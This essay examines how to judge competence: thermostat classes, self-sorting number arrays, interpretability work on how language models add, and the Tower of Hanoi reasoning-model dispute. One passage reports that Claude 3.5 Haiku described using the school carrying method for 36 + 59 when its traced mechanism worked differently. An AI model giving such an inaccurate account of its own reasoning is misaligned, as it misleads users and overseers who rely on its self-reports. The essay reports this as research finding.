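Kagan and colleagues hold that only a Class III system can be an agent, though being in Class III is not enough. They put an ordinary thermostat in Class I.

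Their objection somewhat weakens the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but it is less effective against the claim that there must be a frame. Once somebody has drawn the boundary around the box and decided that only a change of rule counts as adaptation, changing perspective will not make the box adaptive. The three classes can also be tested in much the same way. Kagan and colleagues feed a system a repeating signal and plot its output against its input. A system with memory can give different outputs for the same input, which produces a loop on the plot. If the system is also adapting, the loop drifts over time.

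But the test also needs a boundary. The box on the wall has no memory, so it is in Class I. If we include the room, the system has a kind of memory, because the air stays warm for a while after the boiler stops. That would put it in Class II. If we also include the people who live there, who turn the dial down after a stuffy night, the rule changes because of what the system did earlier, so the system is in Class III. The box is the same in all three cases. We face the same question of where to draw the boundary with a language model and its harness.

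Kagan and colleagues' examples have a similar problem. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for controllers that are either fully on or fully off. They may use "Bang Bang" to mean a thermostat that turns on at 19°C and off at 21°C, which needs a memory because its output at 20°C depends on which of those temperatures it reached last. But in their simulation of a Class I thermostat, the switch flips at regular intervals regardless of the input, whereas a real thermostat flips its switch in response to the temperature. The simulation has no memory partly because whatever flips the switch is outside the system. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries can be fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another, but their three classes do not determine where to draw them.

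The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. Their example of a Class III system is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Two additional quantities slowly adjust how the component responds to its input, and both follow fixed equations. If we count these quantities as part of the rule, the rule changes over time and the component is in Class III. If we count them as part of the component's internal state, the rule is fixed and the component is in Class II. Abel and colleagues described the same choice under adaptivity, where somebody has to say which changes count.

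## Sorting algorithms: how the choice of problem space changes the verdict

A sorting algorithm puts a list in order, for example by arranging numbers from smallest to largest. Computer science students learn several early on, and hardly anyone would call these algorithms intelligent. Michael Levin thinks we may be too quick to dismiss such systems, because people mostly have practice recognising intelligence in medium-sized objects that move through ordinary space at medium speeds.

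Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, define intelligence as some degree of competence in navigating a problem space to reach goals despite obstacles, an idea they take from the psychologist William James. They define a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges, so a system can have a goal without knowing it. The problem space doesn't have to be physical. For example, when experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, the features still move to the right places as it turns into a frog, and Levin describes the cells as finding their way through a space of possible anatomies.

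Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, hold that a claim about a system's cognition is a claim about which ways of interacting with it work. For example, one can change a thermostat's behaviour by turning its dial, and a person's by giving reasons. They call such assessments observer-relative, in line with Dennett's intentional stance, because several observers can usefully interpret the same events in different ways. This observer-relativity is weaker than it sounds, since they also say that experiments have to establish whether a given way of interacting works.

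### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program controls the whole list. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of a rule, so that an array of 100 "cells" rearranged itself, with all the cells acting in parallel. They used three rules, each based on a well-known algorithm:

- A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.
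- An insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger.
- A selection cell has a target position, which is at first the far left. It swaps with the cell in that position if that cell is larger, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right.

All three kinds of array sorted themselves successfully. Whether they did so more efficiently than the ordinary programs depended on which operations were counted. When Zhang and colleagues counted only swaps, the array and the ordinary program were about equally efficient for bubble sort and insertion sort, but the selection array needed 11 times as many swaps as the ordinary program. They then counted comparisons too, because a living cell would also use energy to sense its surroundings. By this count, the ordinary bubble program took 1.5 times as many steps as the array,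 and the ordinary insertion program took about twice as many. The selection array still took more steps than the ordinary program, but only about 1.17 times as many.

The selection array does so much better on the second count because ordinary selection sort makes few swaps but many comparisons. It searches the unsorted numbers for the smallest, moves it into place with one swap, and repeats. For 100 numbers, this takes at most 99 swaps but 4,950 comparisons. The array made about 1,100 swaps, roughly a thousand more, which is a huge increase on 99 but a fairly small one on a total of about 5,000 steps.

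The ties on the first count were inevitable. One hundred numbers form 4,950 pairs, and in a shuffled list about half of these (2,475) are in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and no other. So any method that makes only such swaps needs exactly as many as there are wrong pairs at the start, whether a central program or the cells themselves control the swaps. The bubble arrays averaged 2,449 swaps, the insertion arrays 2,483, and arrays that mixed the two 2,476. With these moves and this way of counting, one version could do better than the other only if its shuffled lists happened to start with fewer wrong pairs.

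### Broken cells

Zhang and colleagues also "froze" some of the cells, so that they never started a swap. Other cells could still move some of these frozen cells, while the rest were completely fixed. The rules had no step for noticing that a cell had failed to move. To measure errors, the researchers counted how many cells in the finished array were smaller than the cell to their left. For all three methods, the self-sorting arrays ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs. But the best rule depended on the kind of damage, as the average errors for bubble and selection arrays show:

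| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, fixed | Selection, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

If an array has one frozen cell that others can move, every pair of neighbours includes at least one working cell. In a bubble array, the working cell will swap any pair that is in the wrong order, so no errors remain. If the frozen cell can't be moved, bubble cells can't get past it because they only swap with their neighbours, whereas selection cells can swap with cells further away. The bubble rule therefore copes better with damage when the frozen cell can be moved, and the selection rule copes better when it can't.

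The error count also overstates how well bubble arrays with a fixed cell are sorted. Suppose the fixed cell is in the middle. The cells on each side sort themselves, but a large number that started on the left can never reach the right. There will usually be two errors, one where the fixed cell meets each half, so the array seems to be 98% sorted. But if we count every pair in the wrong order, however far apart the two numbers are in the array, about 1,270 of the original 2,475 wrong pairs remain, so the array is only about half sorted by this count.

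### Delayed gratification

Zhang and colleagues also looked for delayed gratification, their term for temporarily moving away from a goal to make gains later. They illustrate it with an example from James, in which two magnets separated by a piece of wood will never go around it to reach each other, whereas Romeo would find a way around a wall to reach Juliet.

The researchers tracked the percentage of cells that were larger than the cell to their left. This sometimes fell before rising again, and they measured delayed gratification by how large the gains were relative to the falls. All the algorithms showed some, including the ordinary programs. Something that wandered at random would too, so they checked whether the score increased with more frozen cells, which acted as obstacles. In bubble arrays it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and in insertion arrays from 1.1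 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles, although most of the score was present without any.

Whether these arrays backtrack at all depends on how we measure their distance from the goal. Consider the numbers 2, 4, 1, 3, an example that is not in the paper. A bubble array could sort them as follows:

| Order | Neighbouring pairs in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
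|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap exchanges 4 and 1. This raises the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order from one to two, but lowers the number among all pairs from three to two. The swap therefore makes the list worse by the first measure and better by the second.

Every swap that a bubble or insertion cell makes, with or without frozen cells, corrects exactly one pair. If we measure progress by counting all the pairs that are out of order, these arrays never move away from the goal. Yet bubble and insertion sort are the two methods for which Zhang and colleagues found that backtracking increased with the number of obstacles.

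When no cells are frozen, the count of all out-of-order pairs equals the number of swaps still needed, so it measures the remaining distance for a system that can only swap neighbours. If the only road to a village bends away from it for a mile, a driver's straight-line distance to the village increases over that mile, but the driver isn't taking a detour. Counting only neighbouring pairs is also reasonable, because in the biological analogy tissues stop rearranging themselves once they have the right neighbours, so neighbours may be what matters for an organism. Both counts are correct, and anyone can check them. But "delayed gratification" suggests that the array gave something up, and it did so only by the neighbour count, which its rules don't use.

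### Mixed arrays

Each cell has its own rule, so one array can contain cells with different rules. Zhang and colleagues found that mixed arrays could still sort themselves completely if all the cells were sorting into the same order. In other runs, cells with one rule sorted into increasing order and cells with another into decreasing order. An array of increasing bubble cells and decreasing insertion cells ended up about 74% sorted when measured against increasing order, and about 27% sorted when measured against decreasing order. We have to choose one of these orders as the goal before we can say how well the array did as a whole.

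They also checked how often neighbouring cells had the same rule. The two rules were assigned at random, so the proportion started at about 50%, and it had to end there too because the final order depends only on the numbers. In between, it peaked at 72% for bubble with selection, 69% for selection with insertion and 65% for bubble with insertion. The cells had clustered by rule, even though nothing in the rules lets a cell detect which rule its neighbour follows.

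Part of this rise is chance, since the peak of anything that fluctuates is above its average. In control runs, the two groups of cells had different labels but followed the same rule, and the corresponding peaks were 65%, 57% and 61%. That leaves differences of 4 to 12 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues report as statistically significant.

The clustering may just be due to speed. Cells with a faster rule could reach their places first and stay together until the slower cells catch up. To test this, the researchers used repeated numbers, so that cells with the same number could remain clustered by rule in the finished array. In the mixtures that included selection, which needs the fewest swaps, the clusters lasted to the end, at 65% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain this, but they also describe the arrays as able to "aim for" a particular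 level of clustering. They define a goal as something a system can reach despite challenges, but allowing repeated numbers removed a challenge. If the cells formed the clusters again after someone broke them up, that would be better evidence of a goal.

In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin compared the clustering to a hidden motive that a psychiatrist might find behind a patient's behaviour. He asked Friston, a neuroscientist, what status such things have when they appear nowhere in the code. Friston replied that a description of how a system organises itself acquires a purpose "in conversation, but only in conversation", though talking that way can be useful. If he is right, whether the cells "prefer" their own kind depends partly on how we talk about them, although the peak of 72%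 does not.

### Comparing a search with chance

So far the verdict on the arrays has depended on which moves they could make, what those moves cost and how we scored the result. Chis-Ciure and Levin want researchers to state such choices openly. They start from work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1972), who described problem-solving as a search through possible states, and define a problem space as P = (S, O, C, E, H):

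- S is the set of states the system can be in, including the starting states and the goals.
- O is the set of operators, or moves from one state to another, each of which has a cost.
- C is the set of constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves.
- E is the evaluation, which scores states by how good or bad they are for the system.
- H is the horizon, or how many steps ahead the system looks.

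They then measure intelligence by how much cheaper a system's search is than a blind one:

K = log10(cost of blind search / cost of the system's search)

The blind searcher moves at random in the same problem space, with the same moves and constraints, and each move takes the same effort. If K is 0, the system does no better than chance. Each additional point means a tenfold reduction in search effort relative to the blind searcher, so a system with a K of 2 needs one hundredth of the effort.

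Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food about ten cell lengths away. They estimate that an amoeba would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover this distance by moving at random, but about 100 seconds by following the signal, which gives a K of about 2.2 to 2.3. A different standard formula for random movement would halve the random search time and reduce K by 0.3, which hardly changes the overall result.

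The second example is a flatworm that loses its head when researchers keep it in barium chloride, and by day 37 has grown a complete new one that tolerates the chemical. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that about 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts differ in activity between these heads and normal ones. They suppose the worm must change the right ten of these, which gives about 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. Even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worm took about 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

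This second result depends heavily on the assumption that the worm has to change ten genes. With five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 9, and with three, about 3. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million worked equally well, K would fall by 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline very conservative because they left out most of the worm's genes and considered changes to only ten. But they have no independent evidence that ten is the right number, whereas their estimate for the amoeba rests on a measured rate of random movement.

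They are open about this kind of dependence. They say that K has a value only relative to a stated problem space and "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison. A simple example, which they don't give, shows how much can depend on the permitted moves. Suppose someone starts at one end of a line and walks 100 steps to the other end. If the only moves are to neighbouring points, a blind walker needs 100², or 10,000, steps on average, so

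K = log10(10,000 / 100) = 2.

Now suppose that a jump from any point to any other is also allowed, and costs the same as one step. A blind searcher who picks one of the 100 other points at random each time will need 100 jumps on average to land on the right one. The walker takes the same 100 steps as before, so

K = log10(100 / 100) = 0.

The walker has done exactly the same thing in both cases, but is 100 times better than chance in the first and no better than chance in the second. The choice of problem space still isn't arbitrary, because it depends on which moves the system can make. If the walker can't jump, the problem space should not include jumps. If the walker can jump but never thinks of it, a K of 0 seems fair, and someone who jumped straight to the end would score 2. The possible moves are easy to identify for a person on a line, but people may disagree about them for less familiar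 systems.

K also makes it hard to compare systems that face different problems. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K automatically adjusts for a task's difficulty, because a blind search also takes longer on harder tasks. We can test this with the bubble arrays. If we count only swaps, a blind searcher that swaps random neighbours needs on the order of 100! swaps, a 158-digit number, to sort 100 numbers. A bubble array needs about 2,475, so its K is about 155, compared with 21 for the flatworm. With only ten numbers, the same rule has a K of about 5. K is higher for the longer list, even though the rule is the same, because the number of swaps grows much faster for blind search than for bubble sort.

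Comparing two systems within one problem space is safer, because the blind-search baseline is the same for both and cancels out. The ordinary selection program beats the selection array by about 1.04 points of K if only swaps are counted, and by about 0.07 if comparisons are counted too. The program is more efficient either way, but its advantage looks large by the first figure and negligible by the second.

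### Objections and replies

One complaint about the sorting experiments is that the algorithms they tested are not the familiar ones. The podcaster Brett Hall (2026) criticised Levin's work in *Ep 259* of ToKCast, titled "Bait and Switch". After hearing that critique, vladiim argued in a forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, that once each number controls its own moves, we are no longer studying the original algorithm. Vladiim added that John Conway and Stephen Wolfram showed long ago that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns, so clustering should not surprise us.

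Zhang and colleagues were open about replacing the central program, and tested ordinary versions alongside the new ones. By their measure, the ordinary versions also showed delayed gratification, so the objection doesn't affect that result. The objection is much stronger against the clustering, which can't occur when one program moves all the numbers. The ordinary programs and the arrays do the same task by different procedures, as the 11-fold difference in swaps for selection sort shows. The clustering is therefore a discovery about arrays of independent cells, and gives us no reason to think that the sorting programs students learn have a hidden ability.

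The philosopher Fred Adams (2018) objects to the wider research programme. He argues that people who find cognition in cells and plants have stretched terms such as "learning", "memory" and "decision-making" beyond their usual meanings. In his view, cognition requires internal states that represent things and can represent them wrongly. These states must also be able to represent a thing under one description and not another, as when someone knows that a man is their neighbour but not that he is a spy.

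Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have something like this in a basic form. Researchers can change the pattern of electrical voltages in a one-headed worm without changing its visible anatomy, and if they later cut the worm, it grows back with two heads. The pattern therefore reflects how many heads the worm will grow if injured, not how many it has now. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that this kind of growth can go wrong because of errors in the stored pattern or in how cells respond to it. This reasonably answers the demand that representations can be wrong. It is less clear that the worm represents its heads under one description and not another.

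The reply doesn't help much with sorting arrays. A bubble cell compares two numbers and sometimes swaps them, and nothing in the array corresponds to the worm's stored pattern. A person who delays gratification usually has some idea of the later reward, so Adams would have good reason to object to the term "delayed gratification" here. But his objection doesn't affect most of the measurements. An array can be competent at sorting around a broken cell, meaning able to do it, without having representations. Chis-Ciure and Levin also concede that a high K does not by itself amount to cognition in Adams's sense.

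The philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022) criticises the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists often classify traits by their evolutionary history as well as by what they do. Birds and insects both use their wings to fly, but the wings evolved separately and are made of different parts, so biologists don't treat them as the same trait. Figdor argues that cognitive functions also belong to particular lineages and to the structures that evolved to carry them out. If so, we can't assume that an amoeba and a mammal share a function like decision-making just because their behaviour fits the same description.

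Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that a cognitive term is justified if it leads to new discoveries and better control over a system. They add that their framework accounts for biological differences, because researchers must specify the constraints, costs and horizon separately for each organism. For example, they estimate that the amoeba looks about one step ahead and the flatworm about 22,000. But these figures depend on the length of a step, which they set at 0.3 seconds for the amoeba and one second for the worm. Careful measurements also wouldn't show that the two organisms share a function in Figdor's sense, since that depends on their ancestry. Her objection is therefore strongest against claims that different species have the same cognitive function. It is much weaker against the claim that each finds its goal faster than chance, because an insect can fly whether or not its wings share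 an ancestry with a bird's.

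## A language model that adds numbers: the task and the mechanism

Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for their sorting arrays, so anyone can read them. A language model learns some procedure for addition as its developers train it to predict text, without anyone specifying how it should add. Children learn at school to add the units, carry the 1 if there is one, and then add the tens. If a model gets the right answer by a different method, people disagree about whether it can really add.

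### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Since single neurons tend to serve several functions, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the model using 30 million "features" instead. Each feature is rarely active and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

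Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds only the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

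Neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate is for the whole sum, and as long as it is less than 5 away from the right answer, combining it with the last digit identifies the exact answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found the same features behind the answer in this longer conversation, so the model had correctly described the school method but not what it had actually done. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Adding is therefore a different competence from explaining how one adds, and a test of one is a poor test of the other.

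The paths come from the substitute network, so they are only hypotheses about the model itself. To test them, the researchers changed features in the original model and watched its output. One test used a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active, although the text contains no sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations. Previous measurements in the table had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

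The two paths are probably not the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models whose weights are public: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They studied individual neurons in the middle and later layers, where the answer forms. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

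Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely output. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. No single rule could work out 226 − 68, but many make 158 a little more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

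If a neuron follows a rule about even numbers, silencing it should reduce accuracy more on sums that begin with an even number than on other sums. The researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that matched the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on the others. They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons it would depend on. Silencing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, silencing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they checked.

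On average, the problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong matched more rule-following neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

### Turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and came to almost the opposite conclusion, that the models have learned a mathematical algorithm. They found that the models represent each number by its place on a line and on four circles, a shape they call a helix. The circles are like dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add, a model would turn each dial by the first number and then by the second:

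| Numbers per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the 10-number dial, 6 steps plus 9 steps make one full turn and 5 more steps. The dial passes zero without needing a carry, which fits Sutter, Yao and colleagues' finding that deleting a supposed carry from Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected its sums. The other dials are useful even with a 100-number dial, because its positions are close together and small errors matter more. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use dials for accuracy, much as people add with digits rather than slide rules.

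To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state their formula predicts for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the true state. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. This check matters because a flexible enough mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm.

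The gap in their account is the turning itself. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum takes shape in layers 14 to 18, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b).

They also accept that the models may use other methods besides the dials, and they found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

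### Do the accounts conflict?

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement can't simply be due to different models. Some of it comes from the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation that the neurons take as input. A neuron that is active whenever the first number is even also responds to one side of the 2-number dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of a line and waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and this preserved roughly 75% of those neurons' performance.

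Claude's last-digit path looks similar in function to the 10-number dial, and its rough-estimate path looks similar to the line. This is only a resemblance, since neither of the other studies included Claude.

Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure produces all of GPT-J's answers. If the model combines its helices with a trigonometric identity, it treats every pair of numbers in the same way. If instead hundreds of neurons each handle some of the pairs, there may be no general rule, only a collection of partial ones that together cover most cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would decide between these explanations.

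Both accounts could also be right about different operations. Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. The helix worked well for addition and subtraction, but a general-purpose method of compressing the model's states did better than the helix for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

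Both studies are limited to numbers that the model processes as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use to add depend on separating a number into digits, so a model that processes one digit at a time might add quite differently.

Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. The prompts included extra instructions, without which the models did significantly worse. Kantamneni and Tegmark call all three models competent, but most people would not accept a calculator that, like GPT-J, got about one sum in five wrong. Two people could agree completely about the mechanism in GPT-J and still disagree about whether the model can add, because they have different success criteria or conditions in mind.

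### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for reasoning such as "a language model only predicts the next word, so it can't be adding." They find two mistakes in it. It ignores the training that models receive after learning to predict text, which rewards other things, such as helpful answers. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A model that reliably predicts what comes after "36 + 59 =" has to get to 95 somehow, and adding is one way to do it.

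*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that people also commit the fallacy when they say a model merely does statistics or linear algebra. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator couldn't add, because it merely switches transistors on and off.

Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes a similar complaint about describing language models as pattern-matching engines. He thinks the phrase refers to the pressure that training puts on a model but does not describe the resulting system. He argues that the missing description belongs at Marr's middle level, the level of the algorithm, where all three accounts of addition seem to belong. The boundaries of that level are not always obvious. One could treat the dials as the algorithm and the neurons as its implementation, or treat the neurons' rules as the algorithm. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large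 Language Model Cognition*, holds that anyone who draws such a line in a language model has to justify it.

The inference is fallacious, but its conclusion may still be true, since many models can't add. To show from the mechanism that a model can't add, someone has to specify the sums, establish how the model works, and show that anything working that way would get some of those sums wrong. "It only predicts the next word" leaves out the last step. Millière and Buckner give complexity theory as an example of a better argument, because it can prove that models with a certain architecture can't solve certain problems. These proofs hold only under stated conditions, and changing the architecture or how the model produces its answers can remove the limit.

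We can make this kind of argument about Claude's two paths. The rough estimate has to be less than 5 away from the right answer. For a sum of 95, that allows an error of about 5%, but for two six-digit numbers that add up to a million, it allows only 0.0005%. A model with only these two paths would probably get most long sums wrong, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. This is no reason to doubt that Claude can add two-digit numbers. It may not tell us much about how well Claude adds long numbers either, because Claude might have other mechanisms for them or write out its working.

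### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Knowing how a system works can also undermine a claim of competence based on good results. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. He meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, since it would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally like this, because the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

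A version of Blockhead for addition would be easy to build. A table of 10,000 answers would cover every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and beat all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested. Harding and Sharadin would apparently accept that the table can add these numbers. In their example, Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries, and they say he would have this ability even if he had memorised every Ming vase or used a rule of thumb that was right about all of them. But the table could not add 1 to 100, so it lacks the more general ability that people usually mean by "can add". Block was interested in the further question of whether such a table is intelligent.

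Memorised answers are not a problem in themselves. The school method requires knowing the 100 single-digit sums by heart, such as 6 plus 9, and Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude has memorised them too. The method combines these sums to add numbers of any length, which the table of 10,000 sums can't do.

A right answer can also be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. To detect this, they suggest changing the question in a way that should change the answer, such as replacing 23 with 24. A model that was adding would then output 58, but this one would still output 57. In their other example, they tell the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Here, writing "plus" instead of "+", which should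 make no difference, would probably change the output. Neither example is evidence that the model can't add, because it might get every sum right without these instructions.

Coincidences of this kind also affect real evaluations. BERT, an older language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Harding and Sharadin describe work by McCoy and others (2019), who found that three simple rules largely explained the scores. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

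### Which differences in mechanism matter

Neither BERT nor Claude uses the method a textbook would recommend, but only BERT's method casts doubt on its ability. Ordinary sentences often share words without one following from the other, as with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Claude's two paths give the correct answer for every two-digit sum where the estimate is close enough. A difference in mechanism counts against a claim of competence if it leads to wrong answers on inputs the claim covers. Otherwise, someone can find the difference interesting without changing their mind about whether the system can do the task.

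Mechanisms are therefore useful for choosing tests. If Claude's estimate for 36 + 59 were 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, which is 10 too high. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer 10 too low, and only on sums that need a carry. An evaluator who found answers that were 10 too high, or 10 off in either direction on sums like 32 + 41, which need no carry, would have some evidence for the two paths and would know to look for sums where the estimate tends to be poor.

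Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. Several philosophers have therefore asked what a model's internal workings can add to the behavioural evidence, in works such as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), though they usually ask about understanding.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. One scientist says the first system has the deeper understanding because it scores higher. Another prefers the second because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues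 take neither side and think the answer depends on whether understanding is a matter of what a system can do or what it has inside.

Competence is less open to dispute than understanding. The table does better on that test, but the formula would do better on times that the table leaves out. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none in between, a person who needs the value for 2.5 seconds should use the formula, whatever they think about understanding.

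Evidence about mechanisms can also count in a system's favour after it has failed. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kim and others (2025) on syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Their results suggest that language models can develop a circuit that handles syllogisms the same way whatever the subject, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. Such a model might reject a valid argument because the conclusion is unbelievable. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answer could easily conclude that the model can't follow the logic, even though one of its circuits does.

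## Language models and the Tower of Hanoi: a failed test or a missing ability?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Critics publicly disputed this conclusion, saying the test was at fault.

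Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

### Why ten disks need 1,023 moves

The largest disk can't move until all the others are out of the way on the spare peg. Once it has moved, the others have to move again, onto the top of it. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore means solving it twice with n − 1 disks, with one extra move in between:

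M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each number is one less than a power of two, and the pattern continues because 2(2^(n−1) − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1. Ten disks need 2^10 − 1, or 1,023 moves. *The Tower of Hanoi* (2025) recounts that Édouard Lucas imagined 64 golden disks when he introduced the puzzle in 1883. At one move per second, 64 disks would take about 585 billion years.

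The same reasoning gives a complete method, which is to move the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the smaller disks on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The method is short to describe, but each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

### Where the models failed

Shojaee and colleagues asked each model for a full list of moves and collected 25 answers at each size. Most of the models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked the moves in order. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

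Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves respectively. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks.

The models failed much earlier on some other puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings to solve. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping, accuracy collapsed at four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

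The models also wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the sizes where they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

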